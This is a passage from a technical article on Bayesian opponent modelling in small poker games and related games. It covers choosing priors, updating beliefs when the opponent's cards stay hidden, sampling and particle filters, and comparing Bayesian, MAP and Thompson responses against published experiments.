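| Best equilibrium strategy | 37 | 47 |
| Other equilibrium strategies | 35 and 30 | 44 and 40 |
| Best student program | 34 | 46 |
| Worst student program | -172 | -175 |

The Bayesian program finished first with the equilibrium-centred prior and second to last with the broad prior, which used a count of 2 for every action. A player in this game always has two actions, so the broad prior's counts add up to four at each information set, as do those of the equilibrium-centred prior. The two priors therefore had equal weight relative to the evidence and differed only in where they were centred. Changing the weight had little effect, and totals from one to eight all gave winnings between 44.5 and 48.5.

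Ganzfried and colleagues conclude that an informed centre for the prior is critical. It probably mattered more because they used so few samples. Ten random strategies are unlikely to include one that resembles a competent opponent, and updating cannot add new ones. Winnings rose with the number of samples in their main set-up, but they report results for the broad prior only with ten. With several opponents, adding samples greatly increases the computation, because the program has to consider every combination of strategies. Ten strategies for each of two opponents make 100 combinations, and a hundred for each make 10,000.

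### When the prior still matters after the player has learned the type

In a long match the evidence should eventually outweigh the prior. *An Empirical Study on the Practical Impact of Prior Beliefs* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2019, first presented in 2015) tested whether the choice of prior therefore stops mattering. In the study, HBA played 78 repeated games, covering every distinct game in which two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes without ties. In 21 of the games both players have the same favorite outcome, and in the other 57 their favorites differ.

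HBA always had ten types, the true one and nine generated at random. Some types were evolved decision trees or small neural networks. Others tried to lead the partner into a fixed pattern of play, and some of these punished any departure from it. Matches lasted 100 rounds against a generated type and 10,000 rounds against either of two versions of fictitious play. For the longer matches, the researchers left out games in which one action was always best for the opponent.

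They compared ten ways of setting the prior:

- The uniform prior gave every type the same probability.
- The random prior gave half the types a probability of 0.0001 each and divided the rest equally among the others.
- Four "value" priors scored each type by the payoffs that would result if HBA played optimally against it, then raised the score to the tenth power. The score was HBA's payoff, the opponent's payoff, their sum or their product. A type with a score one-third higher than another's received about 18 times its probability.
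- Four more priors used the same measures, but solved an optimisation problem to minimise the expected loss from planning against the wrong type.

HBA often identified the true type within three to five rounds, and usually within twenty. Yet the prior had statistically significant effects on long-term payoffs for every class of game, type and opponent. Albrecht and colleagues attribute this to the opening moves. Different priors lead to different first actions, and the opponent's reactions change how the rest of the game is played. One of the generated types, for example, punishes forever after a single departure from its pattern. If HBA departs in the first round, identifying the type in the fifth doesn't stop the punishment.

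Looking further ahead sometimes reduced the effect, because HBA could find a way to return to better play. In other cases it increased the effect, because types that behave alike for the next few rounds may differ later, and the prior over those types influences a player's first move only if she looks that far ahead.

The value priors had consistent effects. The one based on HBA's own payoff tended to raise that payoff, and the one based on the opponent's payoff tended to raise both the opponent's payoff and the total. The random prior did not differ consistently from the uniform one, so concentrating the belief on fewer types was not enough to produce a consistent effect. The researchers suggest that a program could compute the prior automatically.

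That suggestion needs care, because a value prior measures how profitable a type would be, and profitable types are not necessarily common. When the opponent was a randomly generated type, all ten types on the list were equally likely to be the true one, so the uniform prior was correct. If HBA had planned to the end of the match, no other prior could have beaten it on average. The payoff-based prior's advantage in those matches must therefore come from HBA's short planning horizon. Albrecht and colleagues compare the effect to "optimism in uncertainty", the principle of trying promising options before there is evidence for them. In their experiments a wrong guess was easy to correct, since the true type was always on the list.

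The prior has no such lasting influence when the opponent ignores the player's actions. In the king-jack game, the player who acted on the MAP estimate lost only $1.80, all of it on her first two hands.

### A procedure for choosing

| Form of prior | What it assumes | How fast it learns | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of policies | One policy is close to the opponent | A few actions | Writing policies, planning ahead |
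| Trained population | Opponents resemble the trained agents | A few actions, if the agents differ | Training a varied population |
| Equal Dirichlet counts | Information sets are unrelated | Many visits to each information set | Sampling when cards stay hidden |
| A few parameters | The same traits show everywhere | Fast, even for unseen situations | Expert time |
| Dirichlet around an equilibrium | The opponent is competent until he shows otherwise | Many visits, from a better start | An equilibrium computed in advance |
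| Uniform over a region | The opponent is inside the boundary | Depends on the width of the region | Averaging over the region |

The player can start by estimating how often she will return to the same information set. If she will see each one dozens of times, a separate Dirichlet distribution for each can work. If she will rarely see one twice, she needs a list of policies or a set of parameters that connects the information sets.

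Next she chooses the centre of the prior. Records of how similar opponents have played are the best source. Without them, an equilibrium strategy is a better start than equal probabilities if the opponents are likely to be competent. She can then remove types that nearly duplicate each other. Albrecht and colleagues point out that similar types lead to similar plans and waste computing time. Types that differ only in how they would have played earlier do no harm if they stay on the list. In one of their examples, two types respond to a betrayal by defecting forever, one more readily than the other. Once the opponent has started to defect, the player can never be certain which type he is, but either type will keep defecting.

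If the opponent reacts to her, she should also simulate the first few rounds under several priors, since an early mistake may be permanent.

Finally, every type that could be true needs a probability above zero. Albrecht and colleagues prove that HBA's predictions eventually become correct if the opponent keeps one type, that type is on the list, and every type on the list starts with a positive probability. A type that starts at zero stays there, just as the bluffing type does after a small bet. To avoid ruling out types too early, Ganzfried and colleagues raise every action probability in the centre of their prior to at least 0.05 before drawing strategies. The minimum has to be small, because their program did very badly when they set it too high.

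A small prior probability is enough to prevent the player's mistake in the opening example. Suppose she gives 1% to a type that bluffs with nine jacks in ten and divides the rest between the bluffing and honest types in the old proportions. After nineteen big bets and one small one, the new type has a probability of 99.8%, and she correctly keeps calling. If she had given it only 0.1% at the start, its probability would now be 98%, and she would still call.

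## Updating the belief when the opponent's cards stay hidden

With two types of opponent, hidden cards caused little trouble because the player knew how often each type bets big and could compare the two figures. Updating is harder when she spreads her belief over every strategy the opponent might use. When he bets big, she learns something about how he plays either kings or jacks, but she can't tell which.

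### The likelihood of a showdown and of a fold

A poker hand can end in a showdown, where both players reveal their cards, or in a fold, where the opponent's cards stay hidden. For each case, Southey and colleagues give the likelihood, which is the probability that an opponent with a given strategy would produce what the player saw.

After a showdown she knows his cards D, so she knows his information set at every decision. If his strategy gives his i-th action the probability βᵢ(D) when he holds D, then

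likelihood of a showdown ∝ β₁(D) × β₂(D) × … × βₖ(D).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The full formula also includes the probabilities of the deal and of her own actions, but these are the same for every strategy he might have, so they cancel when she compares strategies.

After a fold she must allow for all the cards he could have held:

likelihood of a fold ∝ Σ over D′ of β₁(D′) × β₂(D′) × … × βₖ(D′),

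where D′ runs over every holding that the cards she can see do not rule out.

Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and the player folds after he raises twice. Under strategy A, he raises with probability 0.9 each time with a strong hand and 0.2 with a weak one. Under strategy B, he raises with probability 0.65 whatever he holds. The probability of two raises is (0.81 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.425 under A and 0.65² = 0.4225 under B, so the player learns almost nothing about which strategy he uses. If she had called and seen a weak hand, the probabilities of two raises given that hand would have been 0.04 under A and 0.4225 under B, favouring B by more than ten to one.

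### Why the player cannot simply count

When all cards are visible, the player updates a Dirichlet prior by adding 1 to the count for each action she sees.

If the opponent in the king-jack game bets big with a king with probability k, instead of always, a hidden big bet has likelihood (k + q)/2, where q is still his chance of betting big with a jack. Multiplying the prior by k + q produces two terms, one with an extra big bet counted for the king and one with it counted for the jack. No single set of counts describes their sum. The beliefs about k and q also become linked. If the player later learns that the opponent rarely bets big with kings, she should conclude that the hidden card was more likely to be a jack.

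A player who counts only the hands she sees is relying on a biased sample. Two-player Kuhn poker, for example, uses only a king, a queen and a jack. When she bets and her opponent holds the queen, she sees it only if he calls. If she counted only showdowns, she would conclude that he always calls with the queen.

Southey and colleagues found a damaging version of this error in Vexbot, the frequency-counting program they used for comparison. Vexbot could start predicting that its opponent would always have a winning hand to show. It then folded so often that it no longer observed the cards that would have corrected this prediction.

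### One hidden bet

Ganzfried and Sun work out the exact update for a prior equivalent to the following counts:

| Card | Big bets | Small bets | Mean chance of a big bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | 10 | 3 | 10/13 = 0.769 |
| Jack | 4 | 9 | 4/13 = 0.308 |

The player sees one big bet and no card. The two cards are equally likely, so the chance that he held the king is (10/13)/(10/13 + 4/13) = 10/14, and the chance that he held the jack is 4/14. If he held the king, the bet says nothing about jacks, and the mean of q stays at 4/13. If he held the jack, the mean rises to 5/14. Her new estimate is the average of the two:

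(10/14)(4/13) + (4/14)(5/14) = 0.322.

The estimate rises from 0.308 to 0.322. If she had seen the jack, it would have risen to 0.357. By the same reasoning, her estimate for the king rises from 0.769 to 0.781.

The shortcut of adding a fraction of a bet to the jack's counts can fail, as Ganzfried and Sun show. If she adds one hand to the jack's total of 13 and counts 4/13 of it as a big bet, her estimate becomes (4 + 4/13)/14, which is still 4/13. The fraction she adds equals her prior average, so no number of bets would change her estimate.

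Their text describes the fraction as the jack's share of the prior big bets, which is 4/14, but their calculation uses 4/13. Adding 4/14 of a hand to both the jack's big bets and its total gives 0.323, close to the correct answer. But this method keeps a single set of counts, so it loses the link between k and q.

### Many hidden bets

Suppose the player has seen B big bets and S small bets, all with hidden cards. Bayes' rule gives

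posterior(k, q) ∝ prior(k, q) × (k + q)^B × (2 − k − q)^S.

To find the mean of q exactly, she expands the powers and averages each term under the prior. For two big bets, (k + q)² = k² + 2kq + q². The factor of 2 is there because one king and one jack can come in either order. With the same prior counts, the calculation runs as follows:

| Jacks in the two hands | Term | Average under the prior | Posterior probability | Mean of q |
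|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | k² | 0.604 | 0.509 | 0.308 |
| 1 | 2kq | 0.473 | 0.399 | 0.357 |
| 2 | q² | 0.110 | 0.093 | 0.400 |

Weighting the last column by the posterior probabilities gives 0.336. Updating one hand at a time gives the same result.

Ganzfried and Sun's general equation for many observations appears to omit these binomial weights. It counts each division of the bets between king and jack once, regardless of how many orders could produce it. For two big bets it gives 0.331 instead of 0.336, but the error can become much larger. As a run of big bets lengthens, the correct estimate of q approaches 1, while the printed equation's estimate would approach 1/3. The correct limit is 1 because only an opponent who bets big with both cards would produce an endless run of big bets.

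Omitting the weights cannot explain the results of the paper's simulation, where every prior count was 2. That prior is symmetric between kings and jacks, and so is the likelihood of a hidden bet, with or without the weights. The means of k and q therefore stay equal whatever the opponent bets. No matter how much she has seen, the player still thinks a bet is as likely to come from a jack as from a king, so her best response is still to call everything, as it was before any play.

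This symmetry also explains why her results did not improve over the match. Ganzfried and Sun conclude that algorithms need to see some of the opponent's private information to learn beyond the prior, which is true for their prior but not in general. With the counts of 10, 3, 4 and 9, the player starts by folding to big bets but would call after a long enough run of them.

### How far the exact calculation can go

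With two cards and two bet sizes, the expansion has (B + 1)(S + 1) terms. Ganzfried and Sun report that their program took 19 milliseconds for 101 big bets and 100 small ones. With more cards the number of terms grows much faster. If the opponent could hold any of ten cards, twenty hidden observations of a single action would produce about ten million terms. In general, for n possible holdings, m actions and T hands, they give an upper bound on the order of

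((T + n)!/(n! T!))^m.

For a fixed game this grows only polynomially with the number of hands, but it grows exponentially with the numbers of holdings and actions.

Southey and colleagues wrote that the exact posterior can be computed for Dirichlet priors, but that this takes too much computation except in small games with few observations. Ganzfried and Sun dispute this, and their timings show that exact computation is practical in a small game even with many observations. But it is impractical in a game with as many possible holdings as Texas hold'em.

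Their program also often failed to return a number. In one test, they updated on a single hidden bet and drew each prior count at random between 1 and a maximum. The program never failed with a maximum of 50, but it failed in 8.8% of trials with 100, 86.9% with 200 and 99.7% with 500. In a second test, they fixed the prior counts at 2 and varied the number of observations. The program failed in 29% of trials with up to 200 observations of each action, and in 97% with up to 1,000.

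Ganzfried and Sun blame the software library that computed the beta function, which gives the average of each term. The failure rates in the first test suggest that the specific cause was numerical overflow. The beta function is a ratio of factorials, and 171! is too large for the standard number format. The program should fail, then, when the counts for either card add up to about 171, which would happen in 8.8%, 87% and 99.7% of trials. Working with logarithms of factorials avoids the overflow but does not reduce the number of terms.

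### Sampling strategies from the prior

The expansion is necessary only for an exact average over all strategies. For a single strategy, the player only has to add up a few known probabilities to get the likelihood of a bet when the cards stay hidden. Southey and colleagues rely on this when they sample strategies from the prior, a method called importance sampling. The sampled strategies start with equal weights. After each hand, the player multiplies each strategy's weight by the likelihood of that hand under the strategy, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. The work per hand depends on the number of sampled strategies, not on the number of earlier hands.

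The weakness is that one sampled strategy quickly gains most of the weight. If it makes each hand 30% more likely than another strategy does, its weight after twenty hands is 1.3²⁰, or about 190, times as large. In the full space, countless other strategies explain the hands equally well, so the posterior remains spread across them. A sample of 1,000 may contain none of them.

This is why a single strategy dominated the sample in Leduc hold'em after fewer than twenty hands. So few hands leave many of the game's information sets unvisited. Under the independent Dirichlet prior, the correct belief about an information set the opponent could not have reached is still the prior. But once one strategy has nearly all the weight, the player acts as if she knows his action probabilities there too, even though her certainty comes only from the sampling.

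In the king-jack simulation, this false certainty made the player do worse as she saw more hands. With a sample of ten strategies, the approximate Bayesian response averaged -0.07 per hand before any play and -0.31 by hand 100, while the exact response stayed near 0. The sampled strategy that best fits how often the opponent bets big ends up with most of the probability. But each strategy also divides those bets differently between kings and jacks, and under that prior the player cannot learn which division is right from bets whose cards stay hidden. She therefore responds to a division that was sampled by chance as though she had observed it. A sample of 1,000 kept the average loss below 0.01 per hand through 25 hands.

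### When more hands do not lead to the truth

A larger sample delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Ganzfried calls a method consistent if its model of an opponent who never changes strategy approaches the opponent's true strategy as the number of hands grows, whichever strategies the method sampled. He proves that importance sampling with a fixed sample is not consistent, even in rock-paper-scissors, where nothing is hidden after a round.

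One reason is that the model is always an average of the sampled strategies. If the opponent throws rock 80% of the time and no sampled strategy throws it more than 50% of the time, the model's probability of rock can never exceed 50%.

The method can also fail when the right average is available. Ganzfried takes an opponent who throws at random and a sample of three strategies:

| Strategy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Weight after 30 typical rounds | After 300 |
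|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 65.5% | 99.8% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2% | 0% |
| C | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 34.3% | 0.2% |

An equal average of A, B and C is exactly the opponent's strategy, but Bayes' rule assumes that only one of the three produced the whole match. Over three typical rounds, with one of each throw, A has a likelihood of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, C has 0.030 and B has 0.018. These small differences multiply until A has nearly all the weight. The player then throws scissors every time, expecting to win 0.2 per round, but wins nothing on average.

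Ganzfried proposes searching the whole space for the strategy with the highest posterior density. He describes a strategy by the probabilities y of the opponent's sequences of actions, the same quantities that allow correct averaging when one type governs several decisions. The search maximises

Σ over sequences r of (αᵣ − 1) log yᵣ + Σ over hands of log(Σ over compatible r of wᵣyᵣ).

The first part of the expression comes from a prior with parameters αᵣ. The second part has one term per hand, which is the logarithm of a sum over all the sequences that fit what the player saw, with weights wᵣ for the chances of the deals. When a card stays hidden, the sum includes several sequences. The logarithm of such a sum is concave, so if every αᵣ is at least 1, the whole expression is concave, and a search that climbs until it can go no higher has found the strategy that maximizes it. The number of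 terms grows only in proportion to the number of hands.

The result is a MAP estimate over all strategies rather than over a sample. Because this is a single strategy, responding to it may not give the highest expected payoff while the posterior is still wide, as Ganzfried notes.

He proves that the method is consistent under two conditions. The player must have a set of strategies whose combined results would distinguish every possible opponent strategy from every other. She must also keep using each of them in a share of hands that doesn't shrink to zero. If she always plays a best response to her current model, she may not meet the second condition. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who moves first and never bets will never learn how her opponent answers a bet.

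The king-jack game with hidden cards does not meet the first condition because different strategies can produce the same share of big bets, and only the prior makes one of those strategies more credible than another.

Ganzfried tested the method in two-player Kuhn poker, where showdowns reveal cards, against 100 opponents drawn from the prior. By hand 3,000, it was earning $0.573 per hand, compared with $0.557 for the Bayesian best response with ten sampled strategies. A player who knew each opponent's strategy would have earned $0.576. The sampling player therefore lost less than two cents per hand to inconsistency, even with a sample a hundredth the size of Southey and colleagues'. Ganzfried expects the loss to be greater in larger games, because the sample needed for good results may grow exponentially with game size, but he did not test any.

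### Opponents who change their strategy

All these methods assume that the opponent keeps one strategy throughout the match. If he doesn't, old hands become misleading, and the player has to decide how quickly to discount them.

In the two-type example, a single small bet permanently ruled out the bluffing type. Suppose instead that after each hand there is a 1% chance that the opponent picks a new type, with the original probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. After a small bet, the probability of the bluffing type for the next hand is then 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 rather than zero. If he then bets big nine times in a row, this probability rises to 0.86 and she starts calling. The possibility of change also keeps her probability for the bluffing type in the next hand from ever exceeding 0.992, however long the run of big bets.

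Bard (2008), in *Using State Estimation for Dynamic Agent Modelling*, applied the same idea to a continuous range of strategies, using a method called a particle filter. Each particle is one possible strategy for the opponent, and the collection of particles stands for the belief. After every hand the filter takes three steps:

1. It moves each particle at random, according to an assumption about how the opponent changes.
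2. It weights each particle by the likelihood of the hand, adding over the possible cards if the opponent's card stayed hidden.
3. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to those weights, so that likely strategies multiply and unlikely ones disappear.

Bard's opponent moved second in two-player Kuhn poker and avoided plainly inferior moves, which leaves two unknowns: the probability h that he calls a bet with the queen, and the probability that he bets with the jack after the first player checks. Suppose the first player bets with the king and the opponent folds without showing his card. He always folds a jack and folds a queen with probability 1 − h, so the likelihood of the fold is proportional to 2 − h. If the first player started with a uniform belief about h, the mean of her belief falls from 0.5 to 0.44. It would have fallen to 0.33 if she had seen that he folded the queen.

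The opponents in Bard's main tests changed strategy regardless of what the player did. Some switched to a new random strategy with a fixed probability after each hand, and others drifted by small random steps. Each match lasted 1,000 hands, and the filter used 1,000 particles. The first player is at a disadvantage in Kuhn poker, so an equilibrium strategy loses about $56 over a match, while the best fixed reply to the average opponent breaks even. When the filter's model of how the opponent changed was exactly right, the player using it made a profit against all nine opponents.

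When Bard then gave the filter wrong assumptions, results generally got worse as the assumed rate of change moved away from the true one. In one of the worst cases, the opponent switched about once in ten hands, but the filter was set for about once in 500. It lost money, but still finished more than $48 ahead of an equilibrium player.

A filter that assumed no change also did poorly against changing opponents. Bard had to turn off its third step, redrawing the particles, because redrawing particles that never move only removes strategies from the set. Without that step, the filter was the same as importance sampling with a fixed sample and had the same false certainty. A strategy that gained a large early lead could stay ahead long after the opponent had changed. Assuming somewhat more change than there really is keeps the particles spread out, and in these tests it was often safer than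 assuming too little.

The player can also learn the rate of change. In a variant called a Rao-Blackwellised particle filter, each particle records its own changes and uses them to estimate how often or how far the opponent's play changes. This version adapted to fast-switching opponents that a fixed assumption about the rate handled badly. Bard also ran it with the wrong kind of change, assuming drift when the opponent switched or the reverse, and this never cost more than $9 over 1,000 hands compared with the right kind.

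These tests favoured the filter in one respect, because the opponents' starting strategies came from the same uniform distribution that the filter assumed. Exp3, an algorithm that learns which of four fixed strategies earns the most against the player, was a harder opponent. Every version of the filter lost money to it, though much less than an equilibrium strategy would have. Part of the loss came from the seat, because even a player who knew Exp3's current mixture of strategies before every hand would have lost between $4.55 and $7.90 over the match.

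The method's main limit is the number of unknowns. Bard found that 250 to 500 particles performed nearly as well as 1,000 for the two unknowns in Kuhn poker. But the number of particles needed to cover the space grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Southey and colleagues' Texas hold'em model has ten parameters, and covering them as densely as 500 particles cover two would take about 30 trillion particles.

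## Computing a response, and what it earned in poker

Once the player has updated her belief, she must turn it into a strategy for the next hand. Southey and colleagues give three ways to do this. The Bayesian best response uses the whole posterior, the MAP response uses the most probable opponent strategy, and Thompson's response uses one opponent strategy drawn at random from the posterior. In each case she computes her strategy before the hand begins and keeps to it until the hand ends.

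### A pass through the game tree

The player can compute the Bayesian best response with expectimax, a method that averages over everything she cannot control and maximises over her own choices. It has three steps:

1. She builds a tree of everything she could see during a hand, in order: her own card, any public cards, her actions and the opponent's actions. Under each ending she lists the cards the opponent might hold.
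2. For each ending and each holding, she multiplies her payoff by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead there. This is where the posterior enters. For each strategy he might have, she multiplies together the probabilities of all his actions in the hand, then averages these products over the posterior.
3. She works back towards the start of the hand. Wherever the cards or the opponent determine what happens next, she adds up the values of the branches. Wherever she acts, she keeps the action with the highest total.

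For a hand in which each player acts n times, this gives

value = Σ_R₁ max_A₁ Σ_B₁ … Σ_Rₙ max_Aₙ Σ_Bₙ Σ_D V × E[β₁(D) × … × βₙ(D)].

R stands for the cards she sees before each decision, A for her actions, B for the opponent's actions and D for his hidden cards. V is her payoff multiplied by the chance of the deal, and E is the average over the posterior.

Take the two-type belief in the king-jack game after two big bets, when the bluffing type has a probability of 6/7. Each entry in the last two columns is a payoff multiplied by its probability:

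| Bet | Hidden card | Probability | She calls | She folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Big | King | 1/2 | -5.50 | -0.50 |
| Big | Jack | 3/7 | 4.71 | -0.43 |
| Small | Jack | 1/14 | 0.14 | -0.07 |

Calling a big bet is worth -5.50 + 4.71 = -0.79 and folding is worth -0.93, so she calls. She also calls a small bet, and the whole hand is worth -0.64 to her.

She has to add the king and jack rows before she compares calling with folding, because she will not know which card she faces. If she took the maximum in each row separately, she would fold to kings and call jacks. The hand would then appear to be worth 4.36, which she could earn only by seeing the opponent's card.

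The second step averages whole sequences of the opponent's actions, but the three-player program of Ganzfried and colleagues averaged its sampled strategies one action at a time. In three-player Kuhn poker, an opponent who checks may later have to call or fold, so averaging each action separately can lose the connection between his two actions. The program also averaged each opponent separately, which can lose connections between the two opponents. It still won its tournament, but it did not play an exact Bayesian best response.

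The second step makes the Bayesian best response computationally demanding. With the exact posterior, each possible ending of the next hand requires an integral over all possible strategies. Southey and colleagues replaced the integral with a weighted sum over their sampled strategies. The player still has to compute the probability of each ending under each sampled strategy, so 1,000 strategies require 1,000 probabilities per ending. They did this for Leduc hold'em but did not implement it for Texas hold'em.

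### Responding to a single strategy

For the MAP response, the player uses the same sample and weights, picks the strategy with the greatest weight, and computes a best response to it. For Thompson's response, she picks a strategy at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and computes a best response to that one. A strategy with 30% of the posterior therefore determines her play in about 30% of hands. William Thompson proposed the idea in 1933.

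Both methods need a best response to a strategy that the player treats as known. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis, in *Best-response play in partially observable card games*, show how to compute one exactly. If the opponent's strategy is fixed and known, the player is uncertain only about the cards, and Bayes' rule gives her a single belief about the opponent's cards at each information set. A small card game has few information sets, so she can solve the last decisions first and work backwards. She never needs to randomise, because no mixture of actions can beat the best single action against a fixed opponent.

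The researchers tested their method in a poker game with eight cards and at most one bet of one coin. They computed a best response to an equilibrium player from each seat. The dealer won 0.0625 coins per game, which is the value of the game, and the other player lost the same amount. Since nobody can exploit an equilibrium player, the test confirmed that the calculation was correct but did not measure any gain from knowing the opponent.

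A response to one strategy takes less computation than the Bayesian best response, because it needs only one probability per ending. All three methods still need the weights of all the sampled strategies, so updating the belief takes the same amount of computation in each.

In the king-jack game, the two-type belief shows what the player gives up by responding to a single strategy. The table gives her expected payoff in the first hand, when the bluffing type has probability 0.6, and in the third hand if the first two bets were big:

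| Response | First hand | After two big bets |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian best response | -0.40 (folds) | -0.64 (calls) |
| MAP response | -1.80 (calls) | -0.64 (calls) |
| Thompson's response | -1.24 (calls 60% of the time) | -0.66 (calls 86% of the time) |

Thompson's response cannot beat the Bayesian best response on average in a single hand, because none of the replies it mixes can. Southey and colleagues recommend it because a player who always responds to the most probable strategy may never see how the opponent plays in the rest of the game. Thompson's response gives her some chance of playing the best response to any strategy that still has a positive probability, so she sees a wider range of situations. This has no value in the king-jack game, where her reply does not affect what she sees.

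The Bayesian best response is the natural choice when the player wants to earn as much as possible from the next hand and can do the computation. The MAP response is a reasonable shortcut once one strategy has nearly all the posterior probability. Thompson's response makes sense when the match is long and different replies reveal different things about the opponent.

### Two hundred hands of Leduc and Texas hold'em

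Southey and colleagues tested all three responses in Leduc hold'em. Each player starts with one unit in the pot, and bets are two units in the first round and four in the second. The results are averages over 1,000 matches of 200 hands each. For comparison, they also ran an exact equilibrium player and Vexbot, the program that counts frequencies and adapts as it plays.

Against opponents drawn from the broad Dirichlet prior, the three Bayesian players won about the same amount in total, and Vexbot won clearly less. The MAP and Thompson players reached a steady rate of winning within ten hands, while the Bayesian best response player's rate was more erratic and took longer to settle. The researchers warn against strong conclusions because an opponent drawn from a player's own prior is the best case for a Bayesian method.

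The three responses also performed alike against the equilibrium player, and slightly better than Vexbot. No strategy can expect to win against that opponent, so the players differed only in how much they lost. Southey and colleagues explain the similarity by noting that within twenty hands, Thompson's response almost always drew the MAP strategy, and the Bayesian best response was mostly a response to that same strategy.

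For most of each match, then, the three players had nearly the same opponent model. The experiment could reveal a difference between their responses only in the opening hands, when luck makes winning rates hard to measure. So it provides little evidence about how much a full posterior helps when several quite different strategies remain plausible.

Against Vexbot, however, which kept changing its play, the Bayesian best response did substantially worse than the MAP and Thompson players. Southey and colleagues suspect that the prior is partly responsible, because it treats every information set separately and the strategies that remained plausible could call for very different replies. The Bayesian best response had to compromise between them, while the other two players each replied to a single strategy.

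The result does not show that a player gains by ignoring her uncertainty. Averaging over conflicting strategies is correct if one of them is the opponent's, but here none could be, because they were all fixed and Vexbot changed its strategy during play. The weights therefore did not describe how Vexbot would play next, so the theory can't be used to predict which response should have done best.

In Texas hold'em, the Bayesian player used Thompson's response. Over 280 matches it roughly matched the frequency-counting program, with only a small advantage late in the match. The researchers had found the MAP response very similar to Thompson's. They had not implemented the Bayesian best response for this game, so the test doesn't show how a response to the full posterior would perform in the larger game.

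### The same three responses in Kuhn poker

When Ganzfried tested his search over all strategies in Kuhn poker, he also ran the MAP and Thompson responses, using the same ten sampled strategies as the Bayesian best response. The player moved first. To reduce the effect of luck, he gave the methods the same cards and random numbers, and calculated the expected payoff of each hand instead of recording what the player won.

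By hand 3,000, the average payoffs in dollars per hand against 100 opponents were:

| Strategy | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's search over all strategies | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Thompson's response | 0.547 |
| MAP response | 0.537 |
| Best equilibrium strategy for that opponent | 0.173 |

Kuhn poker has many equilibrium strategies for the first player, and the last row uses whichever one earns most against each opponent. A real player would not know which one to choose. Every opponent model still earned more than this equilibrium strategy from the first hand. The equilibrium strategy did profit from the opponents' mistakes, since it earned more than -0.056, the value of the game for the first player, but it gained far less than the others.

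The Bayesian best response earned only one or two cents more per hand than the other two sampled responses. Responding to any reasonable model mattered much more than which of the three responses was used. These opponents also came from the prior and never changed strategy, so this was again a favourable test for Bayesian methods.

### Exact and sampled responses in the king-jack game

Ganzfried and Sun used the king-jack game to make a comparison that was not possible in the poker matches, because the game is small enough to compute the exact Bayesian best response. They drew k and q, the opponent's probabilities of betting big with a king and with a jack, from the prior with every count set to 2. The player never saw the opponent's card.

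The sampled methods used 1,000 strategies. The first column of results gives the average winnings that Ganzfried and Sun report before any play. The second can be calculated directly from the prior and the rules, assuming that each method works as described:

| Response | Reported | Calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 0.4975 | 0.4976 |
| Exact Bayesian best response | about 0 | 0 |
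| Sampled Bayesian best response | about 0 | about 0 |
| MAP response | -0.165 | about 0 |
| Thompson's response | -0.210 | -0.239 |
| Equilibrium strategy | -0.375 | -0.375 |

Thompson's response loses money because it acts on strategies that may be far from the mean. Folding to a big bet is the best response to about 39% of strategies drawn from the prior, and folding to a small bet is the best response to about 9%. Either fold is a mistake that costs the player an average of $0.50 per hand compared with calling.

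The reported loss is smaller than the calculated one, possibly because the simulation counted the prior twice. A program that drew its strategies from the prior and then weighted them by the prior again would favour strategies near the mean, and Thompson's response would earn -0.210, which matches the reported figure.

Double counting would not explain the MAP player's reported loss, which probably comes from some detail of the program. The most probable of 1,000 strategies drawn from this prior is almost certainly close enough to the mean that the best response to it is to call everything, so the MAP player should have earned about 0 before any play. Choosing one of the 1,000 at random would have earned -0.239, which does not match the reported loss either.

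This weakens one reason Ganzfried and colleagues later chose the Bayesian best response for their three-player program, which was that it had significantly outperformed the MAP and Thompson responses in the simulation. The mathematics implies its advantage over Thompson's response but not its initial advantage over the MAP response.

As the match went on, the exact Bayesian response's earnings stayed close to 0, and the sampled versions fell below it because of the sampling collapse. None of them got closer to 0.4975, which a player would earn if they knew the opponent's strategy.

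### Why more observations did not help

The prior is symmetric between kings and jacks, and bets with hidden cards don't distinguish them, so the player always believes a bet is equally likely to come from either card. She estimates that calling averages $0 and folding loses $1, so she calls regardless of the bets she has seen.

Her actual result from calling everything is 4.5(q - k) per hand. Suppose one opponent bets big with 30% of his kings and 70% of his jacks, and another does the reverse. She wins $1.80 per hand from the first and loses $1.80 per hand to the second. If she knew she was facing the second, she could reduce her loss to $0.10 per hand by folding to his big bets and calling his small ones. Both opponents bet big half the time, so she can't learn which one she is facing, however long she watches.

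She learns the sum of k and q from how often the opponent bets big. Under this prior, knowing the sum doesn't help her, because always calling is the best response whatever the sum is. The whole gap between 0 and 0.4975 is the value of knowing how he divides his big bets between the two cards. If he showed his card after every hand, she could count his bets with each card separately, and her winnings would approach 0.4975.

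Thompson's response improves only slightly with observation. If the player drew from the exact posterior, learning the frequency of big bets would raise her average from -0.239 to at most -0.224, because she would still be drawing the division between kings and jacks at random.

A different prior would let her learn from bets alone, contrary to Ganzfried and Sun's general conclusion. Under the two-type belief, she knows that the opponent bets big with every king, so she can infer what he does with his jacks from how often he bets big. In the first hand she folds to a big bet and expects to lose $0.40. Once she has effectively identified his type, she calls the bluffer's big bets, folds to the honest opponent's, and earns an average of $0.20 per hand. That is $0.60 more than in the first hand, and as much as a player who knew the type from the start would earn.

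The prior does not have to be that certain about kings. With the earlier counts of 10 and 3 for the king and 4 and 9 for the jack, the player switches from folding to calling after a little over sixty big bets in a row. She already expected the opponent to bet big with most of his kings, so a run that long must also include many jacks.

Public bets alone reveal only the sum of k and q. To infer more, the player needs a prior that favours some splits of that sum over others.

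## Paying to learn about the opponent

A call that loses money on average can still be right if it reveals a card that helps the player in later hands. None of the responses compared so far accounts for this, because each treats the current hand as the last.

### A losing call that is right

Suppose the king-jack opponent shows his card when the player calls but not when she folds. He is either the honest type, who bets big only with a king, as before, or a new backward type, who bets big only with a jack. The player gives the backward type a probability of 0.4.

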